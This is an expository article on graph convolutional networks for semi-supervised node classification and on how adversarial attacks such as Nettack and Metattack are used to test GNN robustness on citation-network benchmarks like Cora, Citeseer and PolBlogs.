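# Semi-supervised node classification with graph convolutional networks as the standard test of graph neural network robustness

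## Classifying the nodes of a graph from a few labels

Node classification means predicting a class for each node of a graph. A graph is a set of items (the nodes) and the links between them (the edges). The class might be the topic of a paper in a citation network or the type of a customer in an online shop. In the semi-supervised version, people have labelled a small share of the nodes by hand, and a model infers the classes of the rest. The usual model is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours.

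People often have a reason to tamper with graph data. For example, spammers add false information to social networks, and fraudsters manipulate online reviews. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) gave these examples in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of attacks on GNNs for graphs with node features. Researchers have since proposed many attacks and defences, and have tested most of them on the same small task. In this task, the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* predicts the topics of papers in a citation network, given the topics of a few of them.

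### The graph and the task

In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected, so the links among $N$ papers form an $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}=1$ if either of papers $i$ and $j$ cites the other and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. Row $i$ of the feature matrix $X$ describes the words of paper $i$, in the simplest case with a 1 for each vocabulary word that occurs in the paper and a 0 for each that does not. Every paper belongs to one class, its topic, but the training labels cover only a small set of nodes $\mathcal{V}_L$. The task is to assign a topic to every other paper, given $A$, $X$ and the labels of $\mathcal{V}_L$.

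Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per topic. On Cora, a network of machine-learning papers, this means that training uses the labels of about 5 per cent of the nodes, a share called the label rate. Labels are kept scarce to imitate real problems in which labelling is slow. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, give the example of protein shapes, where a single label can take expert crystallographers months of work. Unlabelled examples are usually much easier to collect. Semi-supervised learning aims to use the words and links of the unlabelled papers to make up for some of the missing labels.

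### The graph convolutional network

An ordinary neural network would classify each paper from its own words alone. Each layer of the network multiplies the features by a matrix of trainable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A GCN layer does the same, but first mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours.

The mixing uses a modified adjacency matrix. Kipf and Welling first give every node a link to itself, a self-loop, by setting $\tilde{A}=A+I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Without self-loops a paper's own words would drop out of its new representation. They then count the links of each node, self-loop included, to get its degree $\tilde{d}_i$, and divide each entry of $\tilde{A}$ by the square roots of the two degrees involved:

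$$\hat{A}_{ij}=\frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}}$$

The division keeps well-connected papers from getting far larger numbers than the others, and it gives a neighbour with many links less weight than a neighbour with few. These weights depend only on the degrees, so training does not change them.

A small example shows the effect. Take five papers, P, Q, R, S and T. P has links to Q, R and S, and S has one further link, to T. With self-loops the degrees are 4 for P, 3 for S, and 2 for Q, R and T. Let there be one feature, which records whether a paper contains the word "neuron". Q and R contain it and the other three do not. The new value for P is then

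$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot 0+\frac{1}{\sqrt{8}}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{8}}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{12}}\cdot 0\approx 0.71$$

Repeating the calculation for every node, and then once more on the results, gives these values:

| Paper | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Q | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |

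P does not contain the word, yet after one step it has the highest value, because two of its three neighbours do. (The weights for P add up to about 1.25, so "averaging" is a loose name for the operation. A plain mean over P and its neighbours would give 0.5.)

The full model stacks two such layers:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}XW_0)\;W_1\big)$$

The formula reads from the inside out. $\hat{A}X$ mixes the word features of neighbours. The weight matrix $W_0$ condenses them to a few hidden values per paper, 16 in Kipf and Welling's experiments on citation networks, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second $\hat{A}$ mixes the hidden values of neighbours, and $W_1$ turns them into one score per topic. Softmax converts each row of scores into probabilities that sum to one, so $Z_{if}$ is the model's probability that paper $i$ belongs to topic $f$.

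Training adjusts $W_0$ and $W_1$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{l\in\mathcal{V}_L}\sum_{f}Y_{lf}\ln Z_{lf}$$

where $Y_{lf}$ is 1 if $f$ is the true topic of paper $l$ and 0 otherwise. For each labelled paper the loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability of the true topic: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The outer sum runs over labelled nodes only. On Cora, with 1,433 vocabulary words and seven topics, 140 labels have to fix about 23,000 weights.

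Unlabelled papers have no term of their own in this loss, but they enter it through $\hat{A}$. Suppose that in the example only Q and T have labels. The loss has two terms, one for each. T's output depends on the hidden values of T and S, and the hidden value of S depends in turn on the words of S, P and T. So the words of two unlabelled papers, S and P, help to determine how training adjusts the weights. The algebra is simplest without the ReLU, when the model shrinks to $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$ with a single weight matrix $W$. The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of each training step, is then

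$$\sum_{l\in\mathcal{V}_L}\big(\hat{A}^2X\big)_l^{\top}\,(Z_l-Y_l)$$

During training, each labelled paper contributes its prediction error multiplied by its mixed features, which include words from every paper up to two links away. A word that occurs in no labelled paper can therefore still acquire a useful weight. If a paper is more than two links from every labelled paper, its words are not used in training.

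A prediction likewise depends on papers up to two links away. In the table, S starts at 0 and is still at 0 after the first step, because neither of its neighbours has the word. But the first step gives P a nonzero value from Q and R, and in the second step S receives part of that value. T is three links from the nearest paper with the word, so it remains at 0. In general, a GCN with $K$ layers uses features from nodes up to $K$ links away. An attacker can therefore change a node's prediction by altering only other nodes. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack and distinguish it from a direct attack, which alters the target node itself.

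More layers would extend the reach but can make nodes harder to tell apart. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved that if the mixing step is repeated indefinitely, the features of all nodes in a connected part of the graph become identical up to a factor that depends on degree. The features would then no longer distinguish the classes. Kipf and Welling got their best results on the citation networks with two or three layers, and two became standard.

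### Homophily, and the smoothing that a GCN inherits

Mixing a paper's words with those of its neighbours helps if the neighbours tend to be about the same thing. The name for this tendency is homophily. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, measure it as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$h=\frac{|\{(u,v)\in\mathcal{E}:y_u=y_v\}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

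Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ is the class of node $u$. If P, Q and R are papers on neural networks and S and T are on learning theory, three of the four links in the example join papers on the same topic, so $h=0.75$. Values near 1 mean strong homophily, while values near 0 mean heterophily, where linked nodes mostly differ in class, as in a dating network where each member's class is their gender.

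A single ratio for the whole graph can hide differences between nodes. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) also defines a local ratio, the share of a node's links that lead to its own class, and reports that it varies widely within many real graphs. Even among the five papers, the local ratio ranges from 1 for Q, R and T to one half for S.

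The methods that preceded the GCN took homophily as their starting point. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty treated a problem with two classes, coded 1 and 0. They gave every node $i$ a value $f(i)$, fixed the values of the labelled nodes, and chose the others so as to minimise

$$E(f)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\big(f(i)-f(j)\big)^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$. Every difference across a link adds to the total, so the method can only be right if linked nodes usually agree. At the minimum, each unlabelled node has exactly the average value of its neighbours. On the five-paper graph, with Q labelled 1 and T labelled 0, the solution is two thirds for P and R and one third for S. A cut at one half puts P and R in Q's class and S in T's, which is correct. The values also have a reading as chances: a walker who starts at S and follows links at random reaches Q before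 T one time in three.

In *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues proposed a closely related method in which each node repeatedly combines label information from its neighbours with part of its initial label. They weighted the neighbours with the same square-root degree normalisation that Kipf and Welling later used, though without self-loops. They also stated the assumption explicitly: nearby points probably have the same label. Methods of this kind are called label propagation. On a citation network, they use the links and the known labels but not the words in the papers.

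Later methods brought the words in by training a classifier $f$ on each node's features and adding a smoothing penalty to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_0+\lambda\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|f(X_i)-f(X_j)\|^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary loss on the labelled nodes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement between linked nodes. Kipf and Welling objected that linked nodes need not be similar, so the penalty might limit a model. They removed it and made the adjacency matrix an input of the network. On Cora their GCN classified 81.5 per cent of the test papers correctly. Label propagation reached 68.0 per cent, two methods with a smoothing penalty reached 59.0 and 59.5, and a neural network without the graph reached 55.1. Kipf and Welling copied the figures for the older methods from an earlier paper, so some of the gap may come from differences in tuning. The comparison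 with the graph-free network is cleaner, and Li and colleagues repeated it. Adding only the multiplication by $\hat{A}$ raised the accuracy of a two-layer network on Cora from 56 to 80 per cent, and that of a one-layer network from 53 to 71.

The smoothing had not gone away, however. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, showed where it went. Take the features $S$ that enter the mixing step, and look for a cleaned-up version $F$ that stays close to $S$ and varies little across links:

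$$\min_F\;\|F-S\|^2+c\,\mathrm{tr}(F^{\top}LF),\qquad L=I-\hat{A}$$

The second term is a smoothing penalty of the old kind, with each node's features scaled by its degree. Now start at $F=S$ and take one step of gradient descent. The first term is at its minimum there and contributes nothing, so the gradient is $2cLS$. A step of size $1/(2c)$ leads to

$$S-LS=S-(I-\hat{A})S=\hat{A}S$$

which is exactly the mixing step of a GCN. The match depends on choosing that step size, and it covers the mixing alone, without the trained weights between one mixing and the next. Still, it explains why a model with no homophily term in its loss profits so much from homophily. Each layer pulls the features of linked nodes together before the classifier gets to work on them.

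Using the links can also reduce accuracy. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues built synthetic versions of Cora with adjustable homophily $h$. At $h=0.7$, a GCN reached 85 per cent accuracy, against 72 for a network that ignores the links. At $h=0.1$, the GCN fell to 37 per cent, while the other network reached 75.

Low homophily does not always have this effect. In *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021), Ma, Shah and colleagues trained a carefully tuned GCN on two real graphs with $h$ below 0.25. On both, the GCN beat the graph-free network by about 20 percentage points and also beat several models designed for such graphs. They argue that a GCN needs nodes of the same class to have similar mixtures of neighbours, and nodes of different classes to have different mixtures. For example, if nodes of class 1 link only to nodes of class 2, and vice versa, averaging swaps the features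 of the two classes and leaves them as easy to separate as before.

Their analysis of random graphs with two classes quantifies the condition. If a fraction $h$ of each node's neighbours share its class, averaging over the neighbours multiplies the distance between the typical features of the two classes by $|2h-1|$. This factor is 0.8 at both $h=0.9$ and $h=0.1$, and zero at $h=0.5$, where both classes have the same neighbours on average. Random variation around the typical features shrinks as the number of neighbours grows, so nodes with more neighbours are easier to classify. Homophily is the most common way to meet the condition, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gives it as the reason label propagation remains a serviceable baseline for GNNs.

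### The vocabulary of attacks

An attack on node classification makes small, deliberate changes to the graph so that the model misclassifies more nodes. The changes can affect features, but the most common kind is a structure perturbation, which adds or deletes edges. Suppose an attacker adds a link between Q and T in the example. After one mixing step, the value of T is 0.33 instead of 0. The value of P falls from 0.71 to 0.64, even though the attack did not change P directly, because Q now has a higher degree and therefore a smaller weight. Homophily drops from three links in four to three in five.

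The *budget* $\Delta$ is the largest number of changes the attacker may make. For changes to edges Zügner and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta$$

where $A'$ is the adjacency matrix after the attack. The new link between Q and T uses up one unit. Some attacks must also respect a separate limit for each node.

An *evasion attack* changes the graph after training, so the model trains on clean data and receives corrupt input only at prediction time. A *poisoning attack* changes the graph or the labels before training, so the model trains on corrupt data.

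In the *transductive setting*, the features and edges of the test nodes are available during training, but their labels are not. Kipf and Welling's task is transductive, since $A$ and $X$ cover all papers. In the *inductive setting*, the test nodes join the graph only after training. Zügner and colleagues argued that poisoning is the more realistic threat in the transductive setting, because the model trains on the test nodes, including any changes the attacker has made to them. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that an evasion attack in the transductive setting is strictly speaking an inductive problem in which the attacker's edits are the only new data, which has odd consequences for defences.

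A *targeted attack* is meant to make the model misclassify one chosen node, such as an account in a social network, while a *global attack* is meant to lower accuracy over all test nodes. The attack of Zügner and colleagues was targeted. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) then introduced the first global poisoning attack on GNNs.

Attackers in these studies usually have the graph, the features and the training labels, but no access to the target model. They therefore train their own *surrogate model*, find changes that harm it, and rely on the same changes to harm the target. Both of these attacks use the GCN without its ReLU as the surrogate, because removing the ReLU makes the effect of a single edge much easier to compute.

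Success needs a measure too. The *classification margin* of a node $v$ with true class $y$ is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. In the notation of Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, with $g(v)_c$ for the score of class $c$, it is

$$M_v=g(v)_y-\max_{c\neq y}g(v)_c$$

If the model gives a paper a probability of 0.7 for its true topic, 0.2 for a second and 0.1 for a third, the paper's margin is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If an attack changes the first two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, the margin becomes −0.1 and the prediction is wrong. One correctly classified node can therefore be much easier to attack than another. A single added edge may be enough to change the prediction for a node with a margin of 0.02, while several may not be enough for a node with a margin of 0.9.

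## How citation networks became the default test

The citation networks came first, then the GCN, then the attacks, and at each step researchers reused most of the existing setup. As a result, a test designed to measure accuracy with few labels became the usual way to measure robustness.

### The collections and the fixed split

Kipf and Welling tested the GCN on three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, which they took from a 2008 article by Sen and colleagues on classifying linked data. They followed the experimental set-up of a 2016 paper by Yang and colleagues, who had proposed a rival method called Planetoid. In this set-up, a model is trained on 20 labels per topic and scored by the share of 1,000 other papers it classifies correctly. Kipf and Welling added a validation set of 500 further papers. They used their labels to choose settings such as the number of hidden values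 and to decide when to stop training, but not to fit the weights.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Training labels | Label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 | 5.2% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 | 3.6% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 60 | 0.3% |

Pubmed has seven times as many papers as Cora but the fewest training labels, because it has only three topics. Labels are a little less scarce than these rates suggest, since the 500 validation labels also influence the model indirectly. Most Pubmed papers, about 18,000, are in the graph only as neighbours. The model uses their words and links, but their labels are not used for training, validation or scoring.

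The fixed split made results comparable, so Kipf and Welling could take most of their figures for older methods from Yang and colleagues. They tuned the GCN on Cora alone and reused those settings for the other two citation networks.

### From accuracy to robustness

For their 2018 attack, Zügner and colleagues kept the task and the model but changed the data. They used Citeseer; Cora-ML, a different network of machine-learning papers; and PolBlogs, a network of links between political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election. From each graph they kept only the largest connected component, which is the largest set of nodes that can all reach one another by following links. Instead of using the fixed split, they randomly drew 10 per cent of the nodes for training and 10 per cent for validation, left the other 80 per cent for testing, and averaged their results over five such draws.

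The random split provides labels for a tenth of the nodes, which is about twice the original label rate of Cora, nearly three times that of Citeseer and 33 times that of Pubmed. Unlike the original split, it doesn't give every topic the same number of labels.

Dai and colleagues published a second attack in the same year. It used reinforcement learning to choose which edges to change. According to Zügner and colleagues, for node classification it only deleted edges.

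Soon researchers no longer had to assemble the test themselves. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, describe DeepRobust, a software library for testing attacks and defences on images and graphs. For graphs it contains seven datasets: the citation networks Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed, the co-author network ACM, the blog network PolBlogs and the social network BlogCatalog. It also has five targeted attacks, three global attacks and five defences, but only one model to attack, the GCN. A user can run an attack or load a pre-attacked graph, then train a defence on the result and measure its accuracy. This is convenient, but the edits in a pre-attacked graph are the same for every defence.

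Jin and colleagues used the library to run Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann's global poisoning attack, on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs with the 10/10/80 split. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.1 per cent to 76.7 per cent when the attack changed 5 per cent of the edges, and to 38.4 per cent when it changed 25 per cent.

### How widespread the test is

*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018), a survey later expanded to cover more than a hundred papers, reports that most papers study node-level tasks. The node-level papers it lists as examples all classify nodes in the transductive setting. Similarly, ten of the 14 entries in Jin and colleagues' table of representative attacks involve node classification.

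Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues categorised 49 defences from major conferences and journals in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023). They call Cora ML and Citeseer the two most widely used datasets in the literature, and write that researchers developed most defences using only these two. This is an expert judgement rather than a count, but nothing in the other surveys contradicts it.

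*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) still uses the same graphs in its main experiments. It proposes a defence that adds artificial labelled nodes to an attacked graph before a classifier trains on it. A generative model learns from the attacked graph, with a filter that drops suspicious edges, and then produces new nodes linked to existing ones. The attacker's edits stay in the graph, but the new nodes supply extra labels and their links make the edits a smaller part of the whole. On Citeseer, adding 785 edges lowers the ratio of changed edges to all edges from 25 per cent to about 20.6 per cent.

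Wang and colleagues test this on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and PolBlogs against three attacks: Metattack, the gradient-based Topology Attack, and Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018. When Metattack changes a quarter of Cora's edges, the artificial nodes raise the accuracy of a plain GCN from 47.5 to 61.4 per cent. On the same test, they raise the accuracy of SG-GSR, a recent robust GNN, from 77.8 to 79.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the gains over SG-GSR modest.

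They also go beyond the standard test, with smaller experiments on two much larger graphs, ogbn-arxiv with 169,343 nodes and Reddit with 232,965, and two heterophilous ones, Chameleon and Actor. On Chameleon under the same 25 per cent attack, the artificial nodes raise the accuracy of a model designed for heterophily from 70.0 to 72.4 per cent. Another experiment uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the generator works and can also change the links of the artificial nodes. On Cora the defence still outperforms SG-GSR alone, with 76.9 per cent accuracy against 74.5 in the harder of two versions. Few papers from 2018 to 2020 included such checks. But the main tables still show accuracy on the old graphs at rising rates of perturbation, as those of Jin and colleagues did six years earlier.

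### One name, several graphs

Shared dataset names can make results from different papers look more comparable than they are. Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, and DeepRobust lists them separately. Yet Mujkanovic and colleagues use "Cora ML" for a graph with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, which they extracted from the Nettack code, and Wang and colleagues give the same figures for Cora. In the Nettack paper, Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.

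| Name used | Who used it | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Kipf and Welling | 2,708 | 5,429 |
| Cora | Wang and colleagues | 2,485 | 5,069 |
| Cora ML | Mujkanovic and colleagues | 2,485 | 5,069 |
| Cora-ML | Zügner and colleagues | 2,810 | 7,981 |
| Citeseer | Kipf and Welling | 3,327 | 4,732 |
| Citeseer | Zügner and colleagues | 2,110 | 3,757 |
| Citeseer | Mujkanovic and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | 2,110 | 3,668 |
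| PolBlogs | Zügner and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | 1,222 | 16,714 |

The graph with 2,485 nodes has 1,433 features and seven classes, like the original Cora, so it is almost certainly Cora's largest connected component. Every graph in the table, apart from Kipf and Welling's two rows, is the largest connected component of its dataset. Keeping only this component removes about 8 per cent of Cora's nodes and more than a third of Citeseer's, but none of Pubmed's. The removed papers are in small isolated groups, where a GCN has few neighbours to use and depends more on each paper's own words. The two trimmed versions of Citeseer have the same number of nodes but differ by 89 edges.

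Comparing accuracies requires the same care. Kipf and Welling report 81.5 per cent for a GCN on Cora and Jin and colleagues report 83.1, but their models had different numbers of labels and different test nodes. Results can also differ when the graph, the attack and the number of changes all appear to match. When Metattack changes a quarter of Cora's edges, Jin and colleagues report 38.4 per cent for a GCN and Wang and colleagues report 47.5. Different random splits or variants of Metattack may explain the gap, which is several times larger than many improvements reported in defence papers.

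PolBlogs is a different kind of dataset. As Jin and colleagues note, it has no node features, so there are no words for a GCN to mix. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list 1,222 features, one per blog. This suggests that they used a common substitute, the identity matrix, in which the only feature of a node is which node it is. Kipf and Welling did the same for some random graphs without features. With $X=I$ the first layer simplifies to

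$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}XW_0)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}W_0)$$

so each blog has its own row of trainable weights and the classification depends on links alone. A defence that works by comparing the features of linked nodes has nothing to compare, and Jin and colleagues leave one such defence out of their PolBlogs results.

PolBlogs is also denser, with about 27 links per blog compared with four per paper in Cora. A budget of 5 per cent of the edges therefore allows 835 changes on PolBlogs and 253 on the trimmed Cora, although PolBlogs has only half as many nodes.

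### Why researchers chose these graphs

Researchers in this field seldom argue for their choice of data and mostly cite precedent. Kipf and Welling write that they closely follow the set-up of Yang and colleagues. Zügner and colleagues call Cora-ML and Citeseer well-known and point to an earlier paper that used them. Jin and colleagues take their three datasets from Zügner and Günnemann, and Wang and colleagues say that they follow previous work on attacks and defences. Following precedent is sensible. Sun and colleagues complained that the variety of goals and data made it hard to say which attack or defence was best, and they called for a common benchmark. Precedent can explain why the test stayed in use, but not why researchers first chose it.

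The other documented reason for using these graphs is their size. Kipf and Welling processed the whole graph in every training step, which they considered viable as long as the data fit in memory. This is a mild restriction for the GCN alone, because it needs to store only the edges that exist, but an attacker who can add edges also has to consider the missing ones. A graph with $N$ nodes has $N(N-1)/2$ node pairs, or about 3 million for the trimmed Cora, 194 million for Pubmed and 14 billion for ogbn-arxiv.

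Many attacks compute a gradient for every entry of the adjacency matrix to estimate how much adding or deleting each edge would help the attack. At four bytes per entry, a full $N\times N$ matrix takes 25 megabytes for the trimmed Cora, 1.6 gigabytes for Pubmed and 115 gigabytes for ogbn-arxiv. An attack that also tracks the effect of each edge on training needs several times more memory. Even on Pubmed, Wang and colleagues had to use an approximate version of Metattack.

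Most defences also scale poorly, so Mujkanovic and colleagues could barely test them on larger graphs, as they had wanted to. Even on the small graphs, two of the seven defences they examined took several days of computing time on a graphics processor. Size probably also influenced the original choice of small graphs, but the explicit statements about attacks and defences come from researchers who were already using those graphs.

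One documented reason for using a GCN without its ReLU as the surrogate model is its simplicity. Such a model is equally simple on any graph, so this alone does not favour citation networks. But Nettack usually runs faster on sparse graphs, because its running time grows with the number of nodes within two links of the target. In Cora, where a paper has four links on average, that number is usually small.

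Two further explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. One is that links clearly help classification in citation networks. Kipf and Welling expected the GCN to do especially well where links carry information that the features lack, and gave citations as an example. Their GCN beat a network without the graph by 26 percentage points on Cora. Without a gap like this, a defender could ignore the graph, classify papers from their words alone, and lose little accuracy to an attack on edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues build this into their measure of robustness against global attacks, which counts only accuracy above that of a network without the graph. But none of these researchers says that they chose a citation network for this reason.

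Public code also helped make citation networks the default test. Kipf and Welling released theirs, as did Zügner and colleagues, and DeepRobust then put data, attacks and defences in one place. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave priority to defences with public code and took their graphs directly from the code for Nettack. Datasets spread with the software in this way, along with their trimming and, in this case, a confusing name. Other datasets might have spread as widely with equally good code. Kipf and Welling's paper and code also covered NELL, a knowledge graph with 65,755 nodes and 210 classes, but DeepRobust does not include it.

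### Whether a citation network is a fair stand-in

It is hard to think of anyone who would gain from attacking a citation network, for example by making a classifier file a paper on learning theory under neural networks. The reference list of a published paper is also fixed, so an attacker cannot easily add a citation between two existing papers, let alone delete one. A more realistic attacker would publish new papers that cite old ones. Jin and colleagues list such attacks, which insert fake nodes, as a separate type, but the standard test changes edges between existing nodes.

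One reply is that the citation network stands in for networks that people do attack. Jin and colleagues describe fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit to deceive a credit-scoring system, and spammers who create fake followers to spread false news. Zügner and colleagues imagine a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and uses them to change the prediction for another account they can't control. In cases like these, adding an edge is easy and the attacker has an obvious motive.

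The credit example fits some attacks better than others. It closely resembles a targeted attack that adds a few links to one node. But a global attack may add or delete edges anywhere in the graph, and an ordinary fraudster can't delete a friendship between two strangers. A company's network may also be far larger than Cora. Sun and colleagues mention web and social graphs with millions of nodes.

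More seriously, results may not carry over even between similar graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that a defence's success depends on the dataset. One defence, GRAND, did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. Both are small networks of computer-science papers with high homophily, 0.74 and 0.80 respectively. If the ranking of defences changes between these two, we have little reason to expect it to hold for a network of bank customers. Mujkanovic and colleagues ask whether robustness might be even worse on other graphs, but leave the question open.

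The second reply is that the attacker's motive does not matter, because the test is a worst-case analysis. Zügner and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows all the data but can change only part of it, so that the analysis covers the worst case. Mujkanovic and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the model: how much its predictions can change when the input changes slightly. On this view, the attacker is a way to find the most harmful small change, whether or not a real person would make it. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also be safer against a real one, who knows less.

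This reply answers the objection about motive, but the worst case covers only changes to the graph under test. One successful attack on Cora is enough to prove that a GCN can fail after a few changes to its input, but a defence that succeeds there has only withstood the attacks people tried on that graph, and may still fail against a better attack or on a different graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defence, and expect them to make a reasonable effort to break it themselves.

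## How the standard attacks work

Most attacks that people try on a new defence are several years old. Nettack (2018) is a targeted attack, and Metattack (2019) is a global one. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second global attack, which replaces the all-or-nothing choice of each edge with a fractional one.

All three attacks remain standard comparisons in 2026, and Wang and colleagues use them all. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) reports accuracy under Nettack and Metattack on the usual citation networks and PolBlogs, and *GJDNet* (2026) uses Nettack and a variant of the attack by Xu and colleagues. When Ngo and colleagues allowed each attack to change a single edge on Citeseer and then retrained the GCN, Nettack caused errors on 36.4 per cent of its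 targets, more than any of the newer attacks they tried. The original results below come from a time when there were hardly any defences to test.

### Nettack's two-level problem

Suppose an attacker wants a model to misclassify paper $v$, whose true topic is $y$. In the transductive setting the model trains on the graph that contains $v$, so a change to the graph also changes the trained weights. Zügner and colleagues therefore wrote the attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

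$$\max_{A',X'}\Big(\max_{c\neq y}\ln Z^*_{vc}-\ln Z^*_{vy}\Big),\qquad Z^*=f_{\theta^*}(A',X'),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta;A',X')$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss on the changed graph. In the outer problem, the attacker searches all graphs within the budget for the one that maximises the difference between the retrained model's log-probabilities for the most likely wrong topic and the right one. The expression in brackets is this difference, which is the classification margin of $v$ with its sign reversed. When it is positive, the prediction is wrong.

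If the weights were kept fixed at their values from before the attack, there would be no inner problem to solve, and the attack would be an evasion attack. In a conference talk on the paper, Zügner and colleagues said that this may not be enough, because retraining on the edited graph can restore the correct prediction.

Trying every possibility is not a feasible way to solve the full problem. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, so 2,809 node pairs involve a given target. An attacker who may change five of these pairs can choose from about 1.5 quadrillion sets of changes, and would have to train a new model to test each set.

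Nettack avoids retraining during its search by using a surrogate model. The attacker trains the surrogate once on the clean graph, then keeps its weights fixed while looking for changes to the graph that harm its predictions. The search is therefore an evasion attack on the surrogate. The real model trains on the changed graph only after the search ends. The method does not guarantee that the changes will still work after this training, so that has to be tested by experiment.

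The surrogate is the GCN without its ReLU, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$. The attacker can train it because the standard task supplies the training labels and the whole graph in advance.

### Scoring an edge exactly

Softmax divides all the exponentiated scores of a node by the same total, and this total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. Nettack can therefore drop the softmax and work with the margin of the raw scores:

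$$M_v=[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vy}-\max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vc}$$

Each row of $XW$ contains the scores that one paper would get from its own words. Row $v$ of $\hat{A}^2$ gives the weight of each paper's scores in the prediction for $v$. When the attacker adds or deletes an edge, only these weights change, because $XW$ does not depend on the edges.

For two different papers $u$ and $v$, the weight is

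$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\tilde{d}_v}}\left(\frac{A_{uv}}{\tilde{d}_u}+\frac{A_{uv}}{\tilde{d}_v}+\sum_k\frac{A_{uk}A_{kv}}{\tilde{d}_k}\right)$$

The first two terms count only if $u$ and $v$ are linked. The sum runs over the two-link paths between them, each divided by the degree of the middle paper. Adding or deleting an edge between $m$ and $n$ changes only their two degrees and the paths that pass through $m$ or $n$. Nettack can therefore correct each weight with a few additions and subtractions instead of multiplying the matrices again.

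The method also relies on the GCN being shallow. With two layers, row $v$ has nonzero weights only for papers within two links of $v$, so there are few weights to update. A deeper surrogate would have more nonzero weights in each row and a more complicated formula.

The five-paper graph from the introduction to GCNs can serve as an example. P has links to Q, R and S, and S has a link to T. P, Q and R are about neural networks, S and T about learning theory. Suppose that, with a fuller vocabulary than the single word "neuron", the surrogate gives S and T a score of +1 from their own words and the other three papers −1, where a positive score means learning theory. The target is T. Its row of $\hat{A}^2$ has weights of 0.42 for T, 0.34 for S, 0.12 for P and zero for Q and R, so its margin is 0.42 + 0.34 − 0.12 = 0.64. Nettack would score possible changes as follows:

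| Change | Margin of T afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Add a link between T and Q, or between T and R | 0.14 |
| Add a link between T and P | 0.19 |
| Delete the link between T and S | 1.00 |
| Add a link between S and Q | 0.45 |

The best single change is to add a link to Q or R. P has the same score as Q but is a worse choice, because it has more links and so passes on less.

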